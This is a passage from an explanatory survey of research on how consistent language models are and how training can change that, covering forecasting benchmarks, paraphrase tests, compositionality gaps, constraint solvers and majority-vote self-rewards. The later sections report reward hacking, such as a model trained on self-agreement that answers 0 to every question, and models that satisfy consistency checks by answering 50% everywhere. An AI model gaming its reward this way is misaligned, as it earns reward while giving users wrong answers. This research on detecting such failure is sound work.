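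The training made the model more accurate and better calibrated on new questions. Chandak and his co-authors measured consistency with a benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, which contains questions that resolve by or in 2028. The table gives average violations under the arbitrage metric for some of the ten checks.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
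| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Under the frequentist metric, which allows for random error, the overall improvement was only 4%, and negation got 37% worse. (The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results.)

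Training for accuracy made the model somewhat more consistent, but unevenly. One possible reason for the negation result is that nearly all the training questions asked for a best guess and its probability, so the model had little practice estimating the chance that something would *not* happen. The reward also never compared the model's forecast for an event with its forecast for the opposite.

### Making consistency part of the training

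Consistency can also be part of the training objective, and Andrews's survey of the field mentions two examples. Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed giving forecasters an auxiliary reward for consistency during training. Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to reduce violations of the martingale property, which requires a current forecast to equal the expected value of later forecasts.

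A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later, which is called the martingale property. Someone who says 60% today but expects to say 70% tomorrow, on average, should already say 70%. Researchers can test a language model for this property by having it generate the later data itself and checking whether its predictions drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) analyses a loss that trains a model's short-horizon predictions to match its long-horizon ones, which are treated as a fixed target, as in the semi-gradient methods of reinforcement learning. It proves that if this loss is small enough, the model approximately satisfies the martingale property, and extends the result to questions outside the training data. The property doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who says 50% today and every day afterwards also satisfies it.

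Yuan and colleagues combined consistency with outcomes, and ran the comparisons needed to separate their effects. Their method has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. A group has about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately, using web searches limited to earlier articles, and gives its reasons.
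3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and reasons in the group.
4. The smaller model gives a new probability for each question.

The researchers trained only the smaller model. Its loss has three parts with roughly equal weights: the Brier score on the original questions, the size of any consistency violations within each group, and the squared distance between the new forecasts and GPT-5.1's. The third part discourages the model from changing forecasts without good reason.

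The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions that came out between May and July 2026, after both models' training data ended. The Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%, and violations of the consistency rules fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. On the opposite questions, where GPT-5.1 had done worse, the score improved by 20%.

The next table compares the method with simpler ones. Negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The third column covers probabilities that should add up to 100%, and the fourth covers chains of events whose probabilities should never fall.

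| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Chain violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts towards the group's average | −0.9% | −2.8% | −23.7% |
| Moving forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +27.8% | +5.3% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

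A stronger version of the earlier prompting experiments asked GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent, and this one also measured accuracy. The prompt listed every question, forecast and rule in the group and told the model not to make arbitrary adjustments just to satisfy the rules. The revised forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the originals.

Averaging ten forecasts of the same question did surprisingly well for a method that ignores the consistency rules. The difference between its Brier score and the full method's could be due to chance (p = 0.21), though the full method was clearly more consistent. Random variation between runs causes both errors and contradictions, and averaging cancels some of it.

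The researchers then removed parts of their method one at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Sum violations | Chain violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| No related questions, only ten runs of the same one | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% |
| No reasons, only questions and forecasts | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |

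Neither removing the consistency penalty nor replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original significantly changed accuracy. But without GPT-5.1's reasons, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, almost exactly what projection achieves without training. The gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from learning how to weigh the evidence behind the forecasts.

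The penalty made the forecasts much more consistent without making them less accurate, which is useful in itself. Someone making a decision can't easily act on a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and a 50% chance that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. The method has only been tried on small groups of questions with three kinds of rule, and someone has to specify how the questions are related.

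### Training against a trader

Paleka and colleagues warned that a model trained on a fixed set of checks could learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. They suggested training the model against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail. Dragonevskiy tested a version of this idea in which a trader bets against the model's probabilities and the model's penalty equals the trader's guaranteed profit.

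In the first experiment, the trader chose the most profitable bet from two kinds. The first kind exploited inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation, for a profit of |F(A) + F(not A) − 1|/2. The second exploited different probabilities for the same claim when it was posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, for a profit of half the difference. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Dragonevskiy trained a control version only on facts with known answers and another version on the same facts with the penalty added, running each four times.

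The penalty nearly eliminated the trader's profit on negations, but half the runs collapsed, with the model doing no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from statements about pairs of people. In some of these runs, the model answered 50% for everything. In others, its answers were very confident and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

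The projection theorem guarantees an improvement only when forecasts move to the nearest coherent ones, but the penalty disappears for any coherent set, however far away. A model can easily remove the penalty by setting every answer to 50%, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer can collapse in a similar way.

Dragonevskiy's second experiment added an anchor, a Brier score on the bets' claims whose truth was known. If a claim was true, the anchor pushed its probability towards 100% and its negation's towards 0%. Fictional claims had no anchor, since 50% is a reasonable answer to them. The experiment also used a weaker penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run, judged on separate test questions.

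| | Control, 4 runs | Trader, no anchor, 4 runs | Control, 10 runs | Trader and anchor, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit on negations (median) | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Trader's profit between formats (mean) | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The model became far more consistent without a measurable loss of accuracy. The small gain in accuracy on new facts was within the variation between runs, so there is no clear evidence that consistency made the model more accurate. Four more runs with the anchor and the original, stronger penalty also avoided the collapse.

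The anchor alone could not have produced all of these results. With the anchor but no trader, the median profit on negations was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for the control and 0.0015 with both the anchor and the trader. The average profit between formats was 0.137, no better than the control's, so teaching the model more truths did not stop it from answering differently when the format changed.

A developer may not know in advance which claims are related closely enough to bet on, so in another experiment Dragonevskiy trained a small neural network as the trader. It had to choose among four real bets and four decoys that paired unrelated claims, without labels showing which were real. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the real bets, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as before. Accuracy on new facts held up at 83.6%, but accuracy on chained comparisons was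 lower and less stable, averaging 73.5%.

The results were less stable with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Halving the penalty or strengthening the anchor prevented the collapse, but Dragonevskiy tried each change only twice. Even before this training, the model gave almost every claim a probability close to 0% or 100%. Some of its apparent consistency therefore came from extreme confidence, which can satisfy the checks even when the answers are wrong.

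Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters from a different family, gave better results. The trader and anchor halved the profit between formats, accuracy on facts was 82.2% compared with 77.6% for the control, and five of six runs were stable. But all this evidence comes from small models answering questions with known answers, such as which of two rivers is longer. It doesn't establish whether the same training would make a frontier model's forecasts more accurate, or whether known facts would be enough to keep such a model from collapsing on questions that people can't answer.

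## How often do language models contradict themselves across related questions?

Contradictory answers to factual questions are clearer evidence of error than inconsistent forecasts, because even a good forecaster's probabilities for an uncertain event vary a little from one session to the next. A television series premieres on one network, so a model that names a different network when the question is reworded has made at least one mistake. Researchers also usually know the right answer to a factual question, so they can check how contradictions relate to errors and whether removing the contradictions makes a model more accurate.

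### Rewording the question

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a hidden word in a sentence. The researchers collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y". For the kinds of fact with only one right answer, they compared a model's answers across every pair of patterns for the same fact. The models could choose only from plausible answers, such as a list of networks, which made the task easier.

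The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61% of the pairs. It got 48% of the facts right in a standard wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording. Consistency varied from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership. Three wordings about the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, produced the answers Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg.

BERT-large was more consistent about facts it could get right. Its answers agreed 65% of the time when at least one wording produced the right answer, and 48% of the time when none did. But it also gave consistent wrong answers, such as naming Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for all three wordings that the paper lists. A program that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact would be 100% consistent and 23% accurate.

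Newer models contain far more knowledge, but their answers can still change with the wording of a question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, after filtering out paraphrases that changed the meaning. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The last column gives the share of questions where the outcome (right, wrong or, for factual questions, no attempt) depended on the wording.

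| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Outcome depended on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when scored by its most common outcome across wordings, yet the outcome changed on 23% of the questions. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of the answers from four image-reading systems for pathology, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

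Models also vary when they answer exactly the same question twice. To separate this effect from that of rewording, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, randomly sampled five answers to each of several wordings of a question. On TruthfulQA, two of Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

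Letting a model reason at length before answering does not reliably make its answers more consistent. In the first of these two studies, it made Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent on average. In the second, which used a broad multiple-choice exam, it lowered Qwen 3 models' accuracy by 3 points and the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points.

### Frontier models on easy questions

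*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When models got credit for a group only if they answered every variant correctly on repeated tries, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

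Some of that drop would occur even if errors fell at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then answer four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time, and less often if it had to answer each one repeatedly. Some variants also change the objects or layout of a picture, so the right answer may change too. The exam therefore measures how reliable a model is at one kind of task, and a model can fail it without contradicting itself.

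The scores don't measure how often frontier models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Anyone who knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971 can work out when the book's author was born. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered both parts of such a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap. Researchers now usually report it as the share of whole questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right.

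*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, including finding authors' birth years and the capital of the country where a park is located.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
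| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Larger Llama models had smaller gaps, but the 405-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary users because the prompts showed ten examples of inputs and outputs instead of stating the question, and a two-step pattern is probably harder to guess from examples than a one-step one.

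Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models multi-step questions based on facts they already knew, and required them to answer at once without writing out any reasoning. For example, one question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

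Small models still answer the parts of a question much more reliably than the whole. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models answered nearly every part correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the whole questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. They often gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

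Research on models' internal workings suggests one reason for these contradictions. According to earlier work reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the intermediate answer in its early layers but fails to use it in later ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found many correct answers with no detectable trace of the intermediate step. For example, Llama 3 gave the birth year of a film's director with no sign that it had first identified the director. If a model has learned the answer to a question separately from the answers to its parts, nothing in that process makes them agree.

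Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 models for two related kinds of consistency, and the models did poorly on both. A model has compositional consistency if its final answer stays the same when its own intermediate answers replace the steps that produced them. For example, a model that computes 3 × 4 as 12 should give the same result for 3 × 4 + 5 as for 12 + 5, even if that result is wrong. A model has hypothetical consistency if it can predict what it would answer in a different context. On two-step questions that span different languages, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models got up to 18% wrong despite answering both steps correctly.

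In cases like these, the combined answer would be a better training target than the direct one.

Questions about images can also be split into simpler ones. Jing and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model may say there is an elephant to the right of a white bird, then say there is no bird in the picture. *When Depth Lies* (2026) tested newer models on scenes with mirrors, where a reflection can look like a real object. It linked questions about whether someone could reach an object, or what to do about it, to simpler questions about whether the object was visible and where it was.

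| Model | Errors when a simpler answer was wrong | Errors when both were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 56.5% |

When models answered the simpler questions correctly, they made fewer errors on the harder ones, but still made many. Not all of these remaining errors are contradictions, because knowing where an object is may not be enough to work out how to reach it.

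### Legal judgements

Lawyers and judges often disagree about the right decision in a case, so a tester can't simply mark a model's verdicts right or wrong. Fluri and colleagues instead checked for consistency in two kinds of legal judgement.

The first model, based on BERT, predicted from the facts of a case whether there had been a human rights violation under the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers took 500 cases, used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. When they picked the fact at random, the verdict changed only in cases where the predicted probability had been close to 50%. They then reworded the fact with the most weight in the model's internal attention scores. This changed half of the "no violation" verdicts, but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts. Testing only randomly chosen facts would have made the model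 look very consistent.

The second test used the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each suspect should get bail, then made ten altered versions of each record that were clearly better or worse than the original. Each version changed the number of earlier crimes or switched the latest charge between a minor offence and a serious one. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

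That rate is lower than in the same researchers' forecasting tests, probably because each record contained only a few facts. A model can apply a simple rule to such records consistently, but the rule may still be bad, since even denying bail to everyone would pass the check every time.

### Why predicting text produces contradictions

Language models first learn by predicting text from many people who disagree with one another. Dragonevskiy's example of two authors, described earlier, comes from a theorem that gives the size of the resulting contradiction.

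Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. The first always asserts a claim and the second always denies it. Each author also has a favourite style and uses it in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of their writing, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The rest of the time, they use the other author's style. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text asserts the claim is

(1 + ρ)/2 in the first style, and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second.

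If ρ is 0.8, each author uses their favourite style 90% of the time. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a 90% chance in the first style and 10% in the second. A trader's guaranteed profit is the difference, 80 cents on a $1 ticket here and ρ dollars in general.

Consistency checks would detect this conflict only by comparing answers across styles. Within the first style, the model gives the claim 90% and its negation 10%, which add up to 100%. Training even works against consistency, because a model that answered 50% in both styles would have a higher average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the author wrote). Its loss would be 0.69, compared with 0.33 for the model that contradicts itself.

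Dragonevskiy describes the problem as a mismatch between training the model to imitate text and using it to answer users, rather than as irrationality.

The gap between formats is large in practice. Dragonevskiy measured it in four small models, using the Russian and English question formats described earlier. In the table, a profit of $0.25 means the two probabilities were 50 percentage points apart.

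| Model | Average profit per $1 staked | Claims with a profit above $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | $0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | $0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | $0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | $0.070 | 7.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and about who was older than whom. But for the heights of mountains and lengths of rivers, it often gave near-certain answers that contradicted each other. The median profit there was $0.43 on negations and $0.48 on differences between formats, close to the maximum of $0.50.

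These results fit the theorem, but Dragonevskiy notes that they don't test it. Nobody varied the authors in the training data to see whether the contradictions changed. The theorem also doesn't explain contradictions within a single style, such as the compositionality gap. Some contradictions come from the test itself. Dragonevskiy discarded a first set of results because one answer letter matched the first letter of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers.

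### Reconciling a batch of answers

One remedy leaves the model as it is and corrects its answers together. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, stores a model's answers and resolves conflicts between them. ConCoRD, by Mitchell and colleagues (2022), does something similar for a batch of questions. The basic procedure is:

1. Ask the model a batch of related questions, and record each answer and how confident the model is in it.
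2. List the rules that connect the answers.
3. Give each answer a cost for changing it, which is higher for more confident answers.
4. Use a constraint solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical problems, to find the cheapest set of changes that satisfies the rules.

For example, suppose a model is 90% confident that a whale is a fish and 70% confident that a whale has no gills. These answers conflict with the rule that fish have gills. If the penalty for changing an answer is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in that answer, the penalty is 2.20 for the first answer and 0.85 for the second. The solver therefore changes the second answer, which was correct, to say that whales have gills.

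A third answer can fix this. Suppose the model is also 85% confident that a whale is a mammal, and another rule is that no mammal is a fish. Keeping "fish" now means changing two answers, for a total penalty of 0.85 + 1.73 = 2.58, so the solver drops "fish" instead. A larger batch of answers can correct a confident mistake if most of the answers connected to it are right.

People can write the rules for a subject such as animals. ConCoRD instead uses a second language model to judge whether two answers contradict each other. Those judgements can be wrong, so its solver is allowed to break a rule when the original model's answers carry more weight.

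Both projects reported gains in accuracy as well as consistency, but Dragonevskiy's projection experiment had mixed results, so such gains aren't guaranteed. Solvers are also limited to enforcing the rules that people have listed.

An approach that takes less compute is to have the model paraphrase a question several times before answering it. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, and the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, though some of them mainly guessed more often. Qwen3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

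### Training with a consistency loss

Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT itself more consistent. Their training works as follows:

1. Take a fact, such as which network first showed *Homeland*, and put it into every sentence pattern for that kind of fact, with the answer hidden.
2. Record the model's probabilities for the possible answers in each pattern.
3. Compute a loss that grows as the probabilities for different patterns move apart.
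4. Add BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words in those sentences, and adjust the model to reduce the total.

For each pair of patterns, the consistency loss is

D(Q₁‖Q₂) + D(Q₂‖Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If one pattern gives Showtime 80% and HBO 20%, and another gives each 50%, the loss is 0.42. If the probabilities are identical, it is zero. The researchers compared probabilities instead of final answers because a final answer changes in a sudden jump, which gives the training no direction in which to improve.

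They trained on three kinds of fact and tested on 25 others.

| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Pairs of wordings that agree | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Usual loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Consistency improved on kinds of fact that the training had not covered, and accuracy rose slightly. But nearly half of the gain in consistency, and most of the gain in accuracy, came from extra training on word prediction. Training with only the consistency loss made the model much more consistent but left it less accurate than a program that always gives the most common answer, which scored 24.4%. After further training on reading comprehension, the more consistent model did no better than ordinary BERT, even on paraphrased questions.

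Calanzone and colleagues (2024) trained models on a fixed set of facts and logical rules. The loss for a rule can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy it. In the whale example, the model assigns 90% probability to "fish" and 70% to "no gills". If the two answers are treated as independent, they break the rule that fish have gills 63% of the time, for a loss of −log 0.37, or about 1. Training could reduce this loss by making the model less sure about "fish" or more sure about gills, so it also needs known facts to move the model toward the correct answers. Calanzone and colleagues reported that the improvement carried over to similar facts outside the training set.

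A harder test is whether training on one rule improves consistency on another. Dragonevskiy's training against a trader, described earlier, penalised only conflicts between a claim and its negation and between question formats. Dragonevskiy then tested a rule not used in training: if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. The average violation fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, whereas ordinary training on facts raised it to 0.020. On the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone, ordinary training raised the violation from about 0.07 to 0.118, while a version of the trader training without known facts as an anchor left it unchanged. This result is weaker evidence, because some of the runs without the anchor had collapsed to answering 50% for everything, which satisfies the rule.

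## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

The simplest way to reward a language model for agreeing with itself is to have it answer one question many times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. This method compares answers to the same question rather than to related questions, so it isn't a local consistency constraint. But researchers have seen it fail when training runs long enough, and the reasons are relevant to any method that takes its reward from a model's own answers.

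Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, developed an early version, whose name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Sample many answers to the same question (they used 64).
2. Find the most common final answer, y, and treat it as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer.
3. Give each sampled answer yᵢ the reward R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded answers become more likely.
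5. Repeat with new samples from the adjusted model.

Suppose we ask a model 16 times how many prime numbers are below 100. The correct answer is 25, but a model that mistakes 91 for a prime will answer 26. The table shows two possible sets of samples.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Samples answering 25 | 9, each rewarded 1 | 5, each rewarded 0 |
| Samples answering 26 | 3, each rewarded 0 | 7, each rewarded 1 |
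| Samples giving other answers | 4, each rewarded 0 | 4, each rewarded 0 |
| Rewards that match the truth | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

In the first case, the model learns exactly what it would have learned from the correct answer. In the second, training makes 26 more likely and 25 less likely. Majority voting also produces the same pseudo-label whether the vote is narrow or unanimous. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises it for discarding this information.

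A wrong pseudo-label does less damage when the model's errors are scattered. If three of the 16 samples agree on a wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other 12 are all wrong in different ways, those 12 correctly get no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam, one model's most common answer was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. However, most of those correct rewards were zeros, and when the pseudo-label is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward.

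### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from each test, without the answers, and then measured their accuracy on the same questions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
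| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

When rewarded for agreeing with itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as high on MATH-500 as it did when trained on the correct answers. Training on one test also improved its scores on the other tests. The gains were smaller on harder questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 but only 17 on the hardest.

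Some of this progress may have little to do with reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to the easiest questions shrank from about 2,300 tokens (pieces of text) to 620. Earlier research attributes the first gains from such training to learning the expected output format.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also rewarded models for agreeing with themselves and quickly reached results that rivalled those from training on correct answers. But they found that this reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task any better. Although agreement goes along with correctness at first, the reward can later favour answers that are confident and wrong.

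Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, asked a model trained by majority vote to write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and add m and n. The model correctly worked out that the fraction was 109/33 and the sum was 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that answers 0 to everything always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward on every question.

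### Why voting sharpens what is already there

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that every reward computed from a model's own outputs sharpens the model's initial distribution, making its most likely answers more likely and the rest less likely. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For majority voting, the argument starts from a standard training objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. A parameter β sets the size of the penalty. If the most common answer has probability p, fully optimising this objective changes it to

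p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). The other answers lose probability in proportion to what they had.

Suppose this factor is 2, and the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. The wrong answer's probability rises to 57% after one round and about 96% after five, by which point the correct answer's probability has fallen to about 2%. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time. Actual training takes only part of each step, so it approaches this point more slowly. They extend the argument to rewards for confidence, such as those based on how much probability the model gives its own words.

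*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. One is chance, because the answer that wins a small vote may not be the model's most likely answer. The other is bias, because the model's most likely answer may be wrong. Taking more samples removes only the chance error. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a vote of 15 samples picks the wrong answer 79% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples does so about 98% of the time.

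Zuo and colleagues' models ended up more accurate than their own initial majority votes, which seems to conflict with the sharpening argument. The likely explanation is that the theorem treats each question separately, while training on one question also changes a model's answers to others.

He and colleagues found evidence of both effects, using a confidence reward instead of a vote. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it just became more confident in the answer it already preferred. They then trained it separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems it had got wrong before. They tested only two problems, but the results show how a model can improve on questions it wasn't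 trained on even while training reinforces its mistakes.

### Rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority vote of its own answers matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the vote-based reward kept rising while accuracy on three other tests fell.

Experiments with five rewards varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples, and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

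The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting, performance declined slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If each token has a 90% probability, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Rewards for low average uncertainty made responses too long, because the model padded them with repeated phrases, which are easy to predict.

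The starting model strongly affected when collapse came. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size that had already learned from another model's reasoning still had more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. He and colleagues attribute these differences to how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy before training. They say in their abstract that this, rather than engineering choices, determines the timing, but in their own experiments smaller batches and more samples also made collapse come earlier. The order in which different models collapsed stayed fairly stable across settings.

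He and colleagues turned this into a test called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Among seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as running the full training on all seven. The researchers say the test needs no correct answers, but as they define it, someone must compare the rewards with correct answers to know when the threshold is reached. A developer without labels would therefore need some other sign of collapse.

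### Small sets of questions

Training on fewer questions can prevent this kind of collapse. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. After training on 32 questions, the model had moved about half as far from its original behaviour as after training on 512. They suggest that with few questions, the model can memorise an answer to each one without changing how it answers everything else.

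This would explain why TTRL, which trains on the test questions themselves, often works. Training on 40 AMC problems improved the model's accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024, and accuracy did not fall later.

But a stable model can be wrong. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems where the model's majority answer was wrong and usually led by a wide margin. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct. The model still improved on other tests, but it grew more confident in its wrong answers to those 32 problems.

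Small training sets don't always prevent collapse either. Wang and colleagues trained five models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and training with majority voting collapsed for two of them. Those two had little accuracy to lose, having started at 0.8% and 0.3%. In the run they describe in detail, the most common answer's share rose to almost 100% while nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong. Training with a reward for low uncertainty also collapsed on a set of 83 AMC problems, with a model that had started at 34% accuracy.

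### Rewards from an easier task

He and colleagues contrast these rewards with ones that rely on answers being easier to check than to find, such as LADDER's numerical test for integrals. They tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reaching 54 from 25, 7 and 3 takes some searching, but checking that (25 − 7) × 3 works is quick.

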